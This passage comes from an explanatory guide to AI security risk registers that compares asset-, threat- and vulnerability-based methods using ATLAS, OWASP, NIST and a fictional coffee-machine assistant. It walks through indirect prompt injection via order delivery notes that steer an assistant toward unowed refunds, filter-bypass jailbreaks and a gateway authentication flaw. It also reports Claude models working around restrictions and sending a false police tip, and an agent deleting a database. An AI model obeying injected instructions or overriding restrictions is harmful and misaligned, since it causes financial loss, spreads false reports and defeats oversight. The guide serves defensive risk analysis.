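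2. The team maps what attackers could do to its own system. At each stage, from data collection to deployment, it lists the assets, takes the weaknesses from its existing security analysis, and records what each would let an insider or an outsider do. For components from other companies, it records justified assumptions.
3. The team compares the two lists. An attack is in scope if, for every requirement, the system offers at least one sufficient capability. The team records all the routes by which an attacker could meet the requirements. If a requirement has no match, it records why the attack is out of scope.
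4. The team chooses controls for the attacks that are in scope.

The reasons for ruling out attacks become useful when the system changes. Suppose the coffee-machine company starts training its own model on saved conversations. Any customer can now add to the training data by chatting. The company could search its register for attacks it had ruled out because outsiders couldn't reach any training data, and reconsider them.

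In its third step, the published procedure checks each requirement against all the capabilities in the system together. An attack could therefore appear feasible because an employee has one necessary capability and an unconnected customer has the other. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues tell teams to distinguish between adversaries when they record capabilities, and a team that automates the comparison should preserve that distinction.

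The Intel researchers have built a program for the third step, and *Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems* (2024) describes another asset-based tool, ThreatFinderAI. Experts must still do the first step for every new attack, but they save time by doing it once and sharing the results between products. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues were still building their knowledge base when they published, and they give no figures for the time saved.

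### The enterprise RAG case

Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues tried the method on Enterprise RAG, an open-source design for an assistant that answers questions using a company's internal documents. They began with seven assets: the source documents, the model that converts text into searchable numbers, the database that stores those numbers, the language model, its fine-tuning data, users' queries and the generated answers.

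They then looked for weaknesses. An attacker might bypass authentication at the gateway and manipulate requests, exploit poor access controls to extract data from the database, or get a malicious prompt past LLM Guard, which filters the model's inputs and outputs. To jailbreak the assistant, or make it ignore its restrictions, an attacker would need to craft a query, get it past the filter and receive the unfiltered answer.

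They concluded that the database and documents were well protected and that the filter was the weak point. They recommended concentrating on the filter instead of adding controls everywhere.

That is sensible advice, but the case is weak evidence for the method. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues do not count the threats they found or compare their results with another team's analysis of the same design. The filter was not among the seven assets they started with, and came up only when they looked for weaknesses. In their summary table, they also describe most attacker capabilities as "read", "write" or "execute", so the case does not show whether nine capabilities work better than a few broad ones.

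A second example, an agent that writes and builds Rust programs, shows more clearly why a list of assets helps. The agent can edit project files and run the build tool, and it may have access to credentials for a private package registry. An attacker could publish a malicious package to the public registry with the same name as one of the company's internal packages, then get the agent to add that package without specifying a registry. The build tool would then fetch the malicious version. A review of the model alone would miss this attack, because the damage depends on the project files and the build tool.

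### Finding the assets

The method depends on a good list of assets, and in the cloud a team can compile much of that list automatically. The large providers record the machines, databases and accounts each customer creates, and offer tools for searching those records, such as AWS Config, Azure Resource Graph and Google's Cloud Asset Inventory. A query can return every database in the company's accounts, including ones the security team didn't know about.

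The results show that a database exists, but usually not why it matters. To learn why, teams rely on tags, short labels such as "owner: support" or "data: confidential" that staff attach to each resource. A company can set its cloud platform to block untagged resources, but a developer in a hurry can still label a copy of the customer files "test".

Discovery tools also miss assets that are not separate cloud resources. A system prompt may be a few lines in the application's code, which the team can find by following one request through the system. An employee may also have bought an AI service with a company card, and the team can find such services by checking invoices and outgoing network traffic.

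NIST's draft cybersecurity profile for AI would make the asset list broader than many companies are used to. According to Covington's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the list includes models, agents, keys and data, along with their integrations and permissions. National Law Review notes that NIST also wants end-to-end maps of data flows. These maps matter for the Intel method because a team must know how assets connect to trace a capability from one to the next. When NIST published a *Discussion Essay* (2026) for a working session that spring, it had received more than 1,400 comments on the draft and was still developing it.

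### Bills of materials for models and data

A software bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software. When somebody discovers a flaw in a component, a company can search its bills of materials to see which of its systems use that component. An AI bill of materials does the same for models and datasets.

In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a list of about 50 fields for such a document, in seven groups. The fields for each model include its name, version, producer, licence and hash (a short code computed from the model file that changes if anyone alters the file). Those for each dataset include its origin, its sensitivity and any dataset it derives from. Other fields describe the system's components and the flow of data between them. A team could copy many of these into its asset list.

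A company that uses a model through a provider's service can't compute the hash because it never has the file. In that case, the G7 group recommends recording the value as unknown. This is better than leaving the field blank because it shows that somebody checked.

A company can't put confidential training data in a document that it shares. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (2026) recommends recording identifiers, hashes and processing steps that tie a particular version of the dataset to a particular model. If the company later finds that someone poisoned that version, it can identify every model trained on it without publishing the data.

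There is still no agreed minimum set of fields. Friedman and Leiserson (2026), in *Driving AI Transparency*, point out that the G7 group calls its fields "minimum elements" but says they are not mandatory. They find some, such as "security controls", too open-ended for different companies to fill in consistently, and would start with a smaller set that producers can supply now. A smaller set would probably be more useful for a register too, since a team can search and compare a few consistent fields more easily than 50 inconsistent ones.

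### How complete inventories are

The best recent evidence comes from government audits. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits US federal agencies for Congress, examines the AI inventory of the IRS, the US tax agency. The inventory had grown from 10 uses of AI in August 2022 to 126 in June 2025. More than a quarter of the entries lacked an explanation of how the use would benefit the agency. Several tools were missing, including AI that contractors supplied to help build criminal cases.

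GAO found that another agency, the US Small Business Administration, did not report its first inventory until March 2026, although the government had been developing the requirement since 2020. Officials could not determine the reason for the delay, citing missing documentation and staff turnover.

An inventory can also have every required field and still provide little information. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security's January 2026 inventory passed GAO's check for required information but contained little about how well the department's immigration enforcement tools perform. Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) go further in *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law*, arguing that the department fell short of even minimal federal transparency standards.

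Figures for private companies are scarcer. Larridin's *New Study Shows C-Suite Leaders Highly Confident in AI ROI* reports a 2026 survey of more than 350 senior leaders at companies with at least 1,000 employees. Of these leaders, 38% said their company had a complete inventory of its AI applications. Larridin sells software for measuring companies' use of AI, so it benefits from a low figure. But senior leaders may not know what their inventories are missing, which would make 38% too high.

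These figures are all counts of uses or applications of AI, which are much broader than the assets in a register. A chatbot that answers questions about orders is one use, but it involves customer records, a prompt, a search index and several accounts. An organisation with a complete list of uses would still have to do most of the work of listing its assets.

Public models often have incomplete documentation. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, generated bills of materials for 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads on Hugging Face, a public library of AI models. The average completeness score was 54 out of 100, and the highest was 69. Only 39% of the documents named a dataset, and 10% included an assessment of safety risks. Almost all had text in the description field, but only 211 (0.2%) had a meaningful description.

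Some of these gaps probably come from the software that generated the documents. Fields such as intended use were empty for every model, which is unlikely if the program read the available documentation properly. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the generator may affect which fields appear. The dataset figure is more informative because it varies between models. Of those that cited a research paper, 65% named a dataset, compared with 35% of the rest. A team can't trace a model back to its training data when the dataset is missing.

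### Objections to starting from assets

If nobody lists an asset, the register has no rows for it and nothing to show that it is missing. Critics of this approach can point to the IRS, where the inventory omitted the contractors' tools for criminal cases. Those tools must have handled sensitive information, yet a team working from the inventory would never have considered them.

Starting from threats or vulnerabilities instead only partly avoids the problem of overlooked systems. A vulnerability scanner checks only the systems it is pointed at, and a team that imagines attacks will usually imagine them against systems it knows. It is better to build the asset list from several sources. For example, GAO recommended that the IRS search its existing contracts for AI, which would reveal tools that cloud discovery can't detect.

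Comparing sources also gives a rough estimate of how many services are still missing. Suppose cloud discovery finds 40 AI services, invoices show 30, and 24 appear in both. The team has found 46 different services. The invoices include 24 of the 40 services found by discovery, or 60%. If they also include 60% of all services, the total is 30 ÷ 0.6 = 50, so about four are still missing. The true number is probably higher, because a service that somebody has hidden from one list is likely to be absent from the other.

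Another complaint is that the cloud produces too many assets to list. If a chatbot runs each session in its own container, a temporary copy of the application, 2,000 sessions a day would create 730,000 containers a year, and a register with an entry for each would be too long to be useful.

The team can avoid this by listing the template the platform uses to make the containers, and the account and permissions they share. A weakness in the template affects every container made from it, and fixing the template fixes all later containers. But temporary resources that acquire something of their own, such as a test database into which a developer has copied real orders, need separate entries for as long as they exist.

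Templates make large numbers of assets easier to handle, but growth in those numbers still weakens the original argument that attacks multiply faster than assets. In the Government Digital Delivery Agency's *Cross-agency survey of use cases for artificial intelligence (AI)*, 59 New Zealand public organisations reported 545 uses of AI, up from 272 at 70 organisations in the previous survey. The average rose from about four uses per organisation to nine. The eight types of asset may stay the same for years while the number of individual assets doubles. A team can reuse its analysis of an existing chatbot when a new attack appears, but it has to analyse each new chatbot for the first time.

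The most serious objection is that an inventory contains no information about what attackers do. The Intel method gets this from a knowledge base of attacks, which has to be compiled from research and incidents. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues accept this and recommend combining their approach with attack catalogues. Even then, the method shows only which attacks are possible. Anyone can type anything into a public chatbot, so every attack that needs only a typed message will be in scope, whether criminals use it daily or it has worked only in a laboratory.

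## Starting from threats

A team that starts from threats lists what attackers do, then looks for the places in its own system where they could do it. The argument for this order is that a public chatbot is open to far more attacks than a small team has time to prepare for, so the team should begin with the ones that have worked on similar systems.

Attackers also reuse methods. When researchers at MITRE (2026) mapped attacks on OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can complete tasks without constant supervision, they found "chokepoint techniques" that the attackers relied on. Blocking one such technique disrupts every attack that depends on it, including attacks nobody has tried yet. A list of assets would not show which techniques these are.

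The other argument is that attack catalogues give teams a common vocabulary. The consultancy Thoughtworks (2026) reports an impression from client work that without one, people often overlook security risks or reduce them to a checkbox exercise, though it gives no figures. Two teams that write "prompt attack" in their registers may mean different things. If they use the same catalogue number instead, a manager can compare the registers, and each team can update its own by reading only the catalogue entries that have changed.

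### How MITRE ATLAS is organised

ATLAS sorts attacks into tactics and techniques. A tactic is the attacker's goal at some point in the attack, such as gaining initial access or getting stolen data out. A technique is a way of achieving that goal, and some techniques have sub-techniques.

The July 2026 release of MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) has 16 tactics, numbered AML.TA0000 to AML.TA0015. The numbers do not follow the order of an attack. Reconnaissance, which usually comes first, is AML.TA0002. Lateral movement, in which an attacker moves from one system to the next, is AML.TA0015 because MITRE added it in October 2025. Technique numbers start with AML.T instead of AML.TA. Prompt injection is AML.T0051, and its three sub-techniques are direct (AML.T0051.000), indirect (AML.T0051.001) and triggered (AML.T0051.002), in which planted instructions take effect when a user takes some action or an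 event occurs.

Each technique also has a maturity level, which MITRE introduced in September 2025 (*Updates*, 2025). "Feasible" means that the technique has worked in research, "demonstrated" that it has worked in a realistic test, and "realized" that someone has used it in a real attack. An asset inventory lacks this information. Direct prompt injection is realized and indirect prompt injection is demonstrated, so a team short of time has a reason to look first at the messages users type.

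However, the maturity levels are not reliable enough to use for deleting threats, so it is safer to use them to decide which threats to examine first. Phishing with deepfakes is rated feasible, the lowest level, although its entry cites a scam in which a deepfaked finance chief reportedly cost the engineering firm Arup $25 million. A team that kept only techniques rated realized would drop both deepfake phishing and indirect prompt injection.

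### The OWASP lists

OWASP's list for LLM applications is much shorter than ATLAS and is ranked. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security company's guide to the current edition, gives the old and new rankings.

| 2026 number | Risk | Place in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| LLM01 | Prompt injection | 1 |
| LLM02 | Sensitive information disclosure | 2 |
| LLM03 | Excessive agency: the model has more tools, permissions or freedom than it needs | 6 |
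| LLM04 | Supply chain | 3 |
| LLM05 | Data and model poisoning | 4 |
| LLM06 | Unbounded consumption: somebody runs up huge computing costs | 10 |
| LLM07 | Misinformation | 9 |
| LLM08 | Hidden context exposure (formerly system prompt leakage) | 7 |
| LLM09 | Vector and embedding weaknesses, in the searchable form of documents | 8 |
| LLM10 | Improper output handling: other software trusts the model's output without checking it | 5 |

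A vote among practitioners counts for three-quarters of the ranking, and a record of incidents counts for the rest. OWASP took 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and found enough detail to classify 6,639 of them.

Ranked by incidents alone, prompt injection would not have made the top ten. OWASP, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine, says this is because teams "fight injection hard", so fewer successful attacks reach a public database. That may be right, but a low count could also mean that the risk is rare. Vulnerability databases also mostly record flaws in products, so a successful injection against one company's private chatbot may never appear in them.

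By contrast, voters ranked misinformation near the bottom, although it ranked near the top in the incident data. It finished seventh because the votes counted for more. A company whose assistant acts on its own answers, for instance by paying refunds, has good reason to rank it higher. The list is more useful as a checklist of ten items than as an order of priority.

OWASP (2025) released a separate list for agents in December 2025, with entries numbered ASI01 to ASI10. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, a page from FINOS, an open-source foundation for the finance industry, includes agent goal hijack (ASI01), memory and context poisoning (ASI06) and insecure communication between agents (ASI07). The LLM list covers a model as one component of an application, while the agentic list covers a model that can use tools, remember past sessions and trigger further events. Both lists are needed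 for an assistant that answers questions and pays refunds.

Teams can use OWASP and MITRE together. OWASP (2026) expanded the new edition's mappings to ATLAS, CWE and its own agentic list, so a team can start with ten broad risks and follow the mappings to particular techniques.

### From a catalogue number to a row

The coffee-machine company's register already has a threat for hidden instructions in help documents, T-02. The team now checks it against the ATLAS entry for indirect prompt injection:

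1. The entry, AML.T0051.001, describes an attacker who puts instructions into a separate source that the model reads, such as a database or a website.
2. The team lists every such source in its own system. One is the document store. Another is the order database, which the team had never thought of in this way. Each order has a field for delivery notes, and customers fill it in on the company's website.
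3. The team adds a threat, T-04: a customer puts instructions for the assistant in an order's delivery notes. In the catalogue field it writes "AML.T0051.001, ATLAS 2026.07". It also adds AML.T0053, the technique of using an agent's tools, because the attack ends with a refund request.
4. The team asks what would let the threat succeed. The answer is V-02, because the refund tool does not check whether the company owes a refund. The asset is A-02, the refund money.
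5. The team creates row R-010 from T-04, V-02 and A-02, and links it to the two controls that already apply, staff approval (C-02) and the daily report (C-04).

The team repeats the last two steps for the assistant's other powers, adding R-011 for the order records and R-012 for saved conversations. Both risks arise through V-01, the account that can read everything.

R-010 differs from R-004, in which a customer talks the assistant into a refund. A filter on chat messages would not check the delivery note. The employee who approves refunds may also trust the note more than a customer's word, because it appears in the company's records.

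Only the first step came from ATLAS. People who know the system supplied everything in the vulnerability and asset columns. A team following the Intel method could have found the same field by tracing what goes into the prompt, but this team found it through the word "databases" in the catalogue entry.

### AWS's threat sentence

The threat sentence that AWS uses has five slots. Filled in for the delivery-note attack, it reads:

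*A customer with an order on the website can write instructions to the assistant in the delivery notes, which leads to a refund that the company does not owe, negatively impacting the refund money.*

| Slot | In this example | Place in the register |
|---|---|---|
| Source | A customer | Threat source |
| Prerequisites | An order on the website | No field of its own |
| Action | Writes instructions in the delivery notes | Threat description |
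| Impact | A refund that the company does not owe | Description of the row |
| Assets | The refund money | A-02 |

The prerequisites describe the attacker's starting position. Here, almost anyone could try the attack because anyone can place an order. It is easy to mistake the prerequisites for the vulnerability, which the team still has to add. A second sentence with the same source, prerequisites and action could end with other customers' orders being exposed, and it would need V-01 instead of V-02.

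AWS also recommends writing down the steps of an attack, at least for the most important threats, and attaching controls to each step. In this case, the customer places an order, writes the note, asks the assistant about the order and waits for an employee to approve the refund. Listing these steps helps the company find a control it had not considered, which is to stop the database from sending delivery notes to the assistant. The assistant does not need the notes to answer most questions, and without them the attack would fail before it reached the employee.

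### Two published tables of risks

Teams can also start from a published register. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) presents one for AI agents, called the Agentic Risk and Capability (ARC) Framework. Two of its three authors work for GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency.

Every entry in ARC needs three things:

- An element, which is the part of the system where the risk arises. This can be a component such as the model, a feature of the design such as access controls, or a capability such as carrying out business transactions.
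- A failure mode. The agent fails by itself, an outsider manipulates it, or a tool or other resource malfunctions.
- A hazard, such as a data breach, a disrupted service or the spread of false information.

The rule helps a team think of risks systematically. ARC's 20 elements and three failure modes make 60 pairs, and the team can check whether each pair could cause a hazard. Some pairs make no sense, so Khoo and colleagues suggest keeping only risks that research or real cases support.

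The entries have plain numbers, such as RISK-032, the unauthorised execution of business transactions. At the coffee-machine company, that entry would cover both the customer talking the assistant into a refund (R-004) and the assistant refunding the wrong order (R-006). ARC is a reference list for a whole organisation, and each team has to work out what an entry means for its own system. In one worked example, 38 risks apply to a research assistant that searches the web. Thresholds for impact and likelihood reduce these to 10, which call for 17 controls. Khoo and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet evaluated the framework empirically, so there is no evidence on whether the other 28 risks were safe to discard.

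*Generative AI Models* (2024), from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), groups risks by whether they come from proper use, misuse or attacks, and maps them to countermeasures in a grid. Version 2.0, from January 2025, extends the guidance from language models to image and video generators.

The BSI grid is quicker to use when a team has a risk and wants to know what might reduce it. A team considering dropping a countermeasure can also see which risks depend on it. But as with the safeguards in the Colorado grid, a mark shows only that a countermeasure is relevant, not which weakness in a particular system it would fix. ARC's entries come closer to a register row, because the element at least shows where to look. Neither table names a particular organization's assets, so a team can borrow threats and controls from both but has to supply the rest.

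### From threats to NIST controls

Many organisations already have to show that they meet NIST SP 800-53, the catalogue of security controls for US federal systems. *SAFE-AI*, a framework from MITRE (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025), links threats to AI with those controls.

They divide an AI system into four elements: the environment, which includes networks and storage; the platform, which includes the application software; the model; and the data. Each threat has a row, and each cell contains the NIST controls that matter most for that threat and element. Further columns describe the concern, the residual risk and the related ATLAS technique. The entry for data poisoning looks like this in outline:

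| Part of the entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Environment | SC-07 (guard the network's boundaries), SC-08 (protect data in transit) |
| Platform | None |
| Model | SC-08 |
| Data | AC-14 (limit what people can do without logging in), CM-07 (turn off functions that nobody needs), SC-08, SI-04 (monitor the system), SI-10 (check inputs) |
| Residual risk | The trusted data used for comparison may be incomplete, so checks against it can fail |
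| ATLAS technique | AML.T0020, poison training data |

Kressel and colleagues identify 100 NIST controls that AI may affect and supply interview questions for people who assess them. The division into elements is useful because the same control can require different work in different places. For example, checking inputs to a dataset differs from checking what a user types.

Many NIST controls are too general to be entries in a register. AC-06, for example, is least privilege, and the coffee-machine company's C-01 is one specific way of applying it, so the team should keep C-01 as the identifier and record AC-06 in a separate field.

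The framework fits RAG less well. Kressel and colleagues define AI data as data for training and tuning models, which leaves no obvious place for help documents that a model reads only when it answers a question. They also discuss prompt attacks under "insecure deserialization", which they link to AML.T0050 (abuse of command interpreters). A search of the table for AML.T0051, the number for prompt injection, would miss that entry.

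### Threats without an attacker

ATLAS catalogues what adversaries do, so it has no technique for an assistant that misreads an order number. A team that starts from threats and uses only ATLAS would never write T-03. Kressel and colleagues point out that accidents can have similar consequences to attacks and that defenders should deal with them too, though their own framework covers adversarial threats.

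Other lists fill part of the gap. OWASP's misinformation and excessive agency entries do not require an attacker, and the BSI has a category, proper use, for such cases. ARC's "agent failure" covers an agent that performs badly, behaves unreliably or pursues the wrong goal. Khoo and colleagues cite the coding tool Replit, which wiped a software company's database in 2025 without any attacker involved.

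These threats raise the question of what to put in the threat-source field. Anthropic gives the clearest recent evidence in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026). During tests and internal work, its Claude models took unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, the model met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Fortune (October 2026) reported that Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic described the overall impact as minimal.

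The source in this row is the model, not the developers who gave it access to the internet. The open connection explains how the model could reach the police website, but not why it sent a tip. The register still records people's responsibility by naming a person as the row's owner and listing the open connection as the vulnerability.

A workable rule is that the source of a threat is whoever or whatever supplied the harmful aim or mistake. In a prompt injection, that is the person who wrote the instructions, and the model is only the means. If the model does something harmful that nobody told it to do, the model is the source. The source of T-01 is therefore a customer, and the source of T-03 is the assistant's model.

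The distinction affects which controls count. A filter for injected instructions may help against T-01 but does nothing about T-03, which involves none. Unlike a broken server, a model that works around restrictions looks for another route. A system prompt rule against refunding more than £100 works only if the assistant obeys it, so the team should not list it as a working control against a threat from the assistant itself. A limit built into the refund tool does not depend on the assistant's obedience. Anthropic responded similarly to its own incidents by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

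The incidents are evidence that a model can be a threat source, but they came from evaluations and a developer's internal use, so they are a poor guide to how often a customer-service assistant will be one. The team should record the model's name and version alongside the threat source, since a replacement model may behave differently.

### Objections to starting from catalogues

Someone who copies a catalogue into the threat column will include things that are not threats. SAFE-AI's list of threats includes configuration errors, missing updates and limited backups, all of which are weaknesses. ARC's risks include the deletion of files, which is an event, and a lack of input checks, which is a weakness. Even ATLAS, which is stricter, counts reputational harm and harm to users as techniques (AML.T0048.001 and AML.T0048.003), although they are results of an attack. This confusion makes rows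 hard to write, because a team that enters "configuration errors" as a threat has nothing left to put in the vulnerability column.

The remedy is to sort each catalogue entry before adding it. A weakness goes in the vulnerability list, and a harm helps to describe a row's impact. Excessive agency, for example, is mostly a label for the coffee-machine company's V-01 and V-02. Since some of the best-known entries are weaknesses, the vulnerability list needs a field for catalogue numbers too.

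Renumbering causes more trouble with OWASP than with MITRE. Only LLM01 and LLM02 refer to the same risks in OWASP's 2025 and 2026 editions. MITRE keeps its numbers but sometimes changes what they cover. AML.T0053 was "LLM Plugin Compromise" when Kressel and colleagues used it in April 2025. It is now "AI Agent Tool Invocation" and also covers the misuse of tools that are working normally.

Catalogues can also become inconsistent with each other. ATLAS borrows many of its tactics from ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on conventional systems. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), ATT&CK split its Defense Evasion tactic in two in April 2026, but ATLAS still had a single tactic of that name in July.

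None of this damages a register that has its own identifiers and records the edition beside every external number. The team still has to review its mappings when a new edition appears, but reviewing ten OWASP risks is a short job. OWASP has made this review easier by replacing the links scattered through the 2025 edition with one appendix that maps all ten risks to specific versions of nine other frameworks.

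The charge that catalogues lag behind attackers is harder to answer. In March 2026, MITRE added a sub-technique to ATLAS in which attackers look for paths from a user's input to a command the computer will run (AML.T0084.003). The entry cites a research paper from September 2023. A team that relied on ATLAS for its list of threats would have had no entry for that method during the two and a half years in between.

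Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, report that ATLAS now has monthly releases and a process for analysing major incidents quickly. The project they describe also helped add more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques. Monthly releases shorten the wait between MITRE accepting a technique and publishing it, but somebody still has to notice the attack and submit it. Many new attacks are also variants of old techniques. A new jailbreak, for example, will probably fit AML.T0054, which already covers role-play, translation and many other tricks.

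Faster releases cannot help with attacks that depend on one company's own design. No public catalogue will cover the coffee-machine company's refund tool or the odd way its order database handles delivery notes. The team has to find those threats itself and should add them to the register with the catalogue field marked "none" so that nobody later deletes them for lacking a number.

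## Starting from vulnerabilities

Starting from vulnerabilities is appealing because the work is concrete. People can disagree about how likely an attack is or how much an asset matters, but a scan can show whether a server runs an out-of-date program. Whoever maintains the server can then install the update and scan again to confirm that the flaw is gone.

A fix also works against every attacker who would have used the flaw, including those the team has never heard of. This matters more when attackers keep changing their tools. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that, according to threat analysts, hackers increasingly write new software for each attack, which makes groups harder to recognise by their tools. A register built around those tools would soon be out of date, but all of them could still be used against an unpatched server.

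### Known weaknesses and AI-assisted attacks

The best recent evidence for this approach comes from *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), published in November by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). It deals with attackers who use "agentic offensive frameworks", software originally intended for security testing that lets an AI model carry out an attack. The NCSC had seen a marked rise in such attacks since September. Attackers run the software on cheap open models or on illegally resold access to commercial ones.

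The software tries to exploit everything a target has on the internet in quick succession, so a forgotten server gets as much attention as an important one. Johnson reports an example from Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike, in which an attacker chose a healthcare organisation in Argentina and asked a model to find a way in, without suggesting where to look. Within 90 minutes the agent had found and exploited an SQL injection flaw, a type programmers have long known how to prevent.

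According to the NCSC officials, none of the weaknesses in these attacks was new, and good practice would have prevented nearly all of what they had seen. They also wrote that the tools give a typical attacker no new capability (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The agency's head, Richard Horne, had made a similar argument three weeks earlier, blaming vulnerabilities that organisations have "tolerated for far too long" (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

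This is a strong reason to fix known flaws early, but a weaker reason to build the whole register from a scanner's output, because the NCSC's idea of good practice is much broader than patching. It includes zero trust, for example, in which the system checks that every request is allowed, even if it comes from inside the company's own network. The attacks were also mostly ordinary break-ins through internet-connected systems, so they are little guide to how often a customer will persuade a chatbot to give a refund.

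A week later, the NCSC published a warning, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). Two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test built by Britain's AI Security Institute, although the testers had not planted a flaw for them to find. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) summarises the agency's advice as patching within hours and exposing less to the internet. Patching helps only after somebody has found the flaw and written a fix. Exposing less also helps against unpublished flaws, because outsiders can't directly attack a server they can't reach.

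### CVE, CWE and lists of exploited flaws

A team can use a CVE number to match a scanner's finding and a supplier's announcement to the register row for the same flaw. A CWE number identifies the type of mistake, which helps the team look for others like it, including in its own code, where no CVE applies.

Neither number shows whether anyone is exploiting the flaw. Many teams check the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue for that, a public list kept by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Each entry has a deadline for US federal civilian agencies to deal with the flaw. 0dayNews' *CISA KEV Remediation Deadlines* counted 1,814 entries in early December 2026.

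The KEV catalogue has become more useful as the number of CVEs has grown. *CISA's CVE program shake-up* (O'Flaherty, 2026) gives a forecast of 96,000 new CVEs for 2026, driven partly by researchers using AI to find flaws. The actual number had passed 100,000 by 18 November, according to *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026). By contrast, *CISA KEV 2026* (KBY Technologies, 2026) reports 324 additions to the KEV catalogue between January and 27 November, or about seven a week, which is few enough for one person to read.

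A flaw's absence from the list is weak evidence that it is safe, because CISA adds a flaw only if it has a CVE number and CISA knows of an attack.

Fixing everything at once also has drawbacks. Johnson mentions recent outages in the US that appear to result partly from widespread patching of flaws found with AI. A team that updates the software behind a live assistant should test the update first, even if the flaw is urgent.

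### From a scan finding to a row

LiteLLM is open-source software that lets an application use many companies' models through a single interface. It can run as a gateway, a server that passes requests to the models. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)* explains that companies use it to manage costs and API keys (the credentials for each model service) in one place.

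On 2 September 2026, CISA added seven flaws to its catalogue, including one in LiteLLM, as eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026) reports. The flaw, CVE-2026-59822, affects every version before 1.84.0. The news site Forkast gives its severity as 8.8 out of 10 and describes how it works. It involves the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect AI applications to tools and data:

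1. A stranger asks the gateway for an MCP session and presents a made-up token, a string of characters that is supposed to work like a ticket.
2. LiteLLM checks the token against its keys, and the check fails.
3. Instead of refusing the request, LiteLLM falls back on a procedure for passing tokens through to another service. It replaces the failed result with an empty authorisation record.
4. The later permission checks do not stop a session with an empty record, so the stranger gets in.

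Suppose the coffee-machine company runs an older version of LiteLLM and has connected its order database and refund tool through it. A scanner reports the CVE number, the machine and the installed version. The team turns this into rows:

1. It confirms the finding and checks where else the same version is running.
2. It adds a vulnerability, V-05: the gateway accepts made-up tokens. It fills in the component, the date and the CVE number. In the CWE field it writes CWE-287, improper authentication.
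3. It asks who could exploit the flaw. The gateway is open to the internet, so anyone could. The team adds a threat, T-05: an outsider connects to the gateway and uses the company's tools directly.
4. It asks what those tools can reach. The answers are the order records (A-01) and the refund money (A-02), so it creates R-013 and R-014.
5. It links the existing controls. Staff approval (C-02) and the daily report (C-04) still apply to refunds. The order records have only C-01, which is still planned.
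6. It assigns V-05 to the person who runs the gateway. Once that person has installed version 1.84.0 or later and a new scan is clean, the team marks V-05 as fixed and closes both rows.

The scanner supplied most of the first two steps, and people who know the system supplied the rest and determined how much the flaw mattered. The same software version on a test machine with no tools connected would still score 8.8, but an intruder would find very little to steal.

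The team might also add a control, C-05, that lets only the assistant's own server connect to the gateway. C-05 would have kept outsiders from reaching the flaw even before anyone knew about it, so it should stay in the register after the upgrade to protect against similar flaws.

Another vulnerability will probably follow. Attackers have also exploited CVE-2026-42271, a different LiteLLM flaw that lets them inject commands. A third flaw, CVE-2026-48710, is in Starlette, a web framework used by LiteLLM and by vLLM, a program for running models on a company's own machines. The coffee-machine company may never have heard of Starlette, but a software bill of materials would list it. The team then has to check whether its LiteLLM upgrade also replaces the faulty version of Starlette.

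A scanner would do much worse on the four vulnerabilities the company already knew about. A tool that checks cloud permissions might notice that the assistant's account has too many permissions (V-01). The other three are gaps in the company's design and procedures, which can exist even when all the software is up to date. A team that starts from vulnerabilities therefore needs to review its design and working practices as well as its scan results.

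### The National Vulnerability Database

A new CVE record may contain little more than a description. *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization* (Poireault, 2026) explains that NIST's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) copies each new record within about an hour. Analysts then add details such as a severity score and a list of affected versions, a step NIST calls enrichment.

NIST can no longer enrich the record of every flaw. CVE submissions rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025. In 2025, its analysts enriched nearly 42,000 records, 45% more than in any earlier year, and still fell behind. NIST computer scientist Harold Booth told a conference, "Our ability to keep up is just not there," according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities*. At the 2025 rate, NIST would enrich only about two in five of the CVEs published in 2026.

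NIST (2026) therefore changed its rules on 15 April.

| Task | Earlier practice | Since April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | NIST aimed to enrich every CVE | NIST enriches priority CVEs and labels the others "Lowest Priority" |
| Severity scores | NIST gave every CVE its own score | NIST does not routinely add a second score if the submitter gave one |
| Changes to enriched records | NIST analysed every changed record again | NIST does so only if it knows that the change affects the details it added |
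| Backlog | Older records waited for enrichment | Records from before 1 March 2026 are "Not Scheduled" |

The label "Lowest Priority" describes a flaw's place in NIST's queue, so a team should not copy it into a register as a measure of risk. SecurityWeek quotes NIST's warning that these flaws "may have a significant impact on affected systems". NIST prioritises flaws that could do widespread harm and those on CISA's exploited list, so a flaw in a specialised AI library might not qualify even if it could be disastrous for the few companies that use it.

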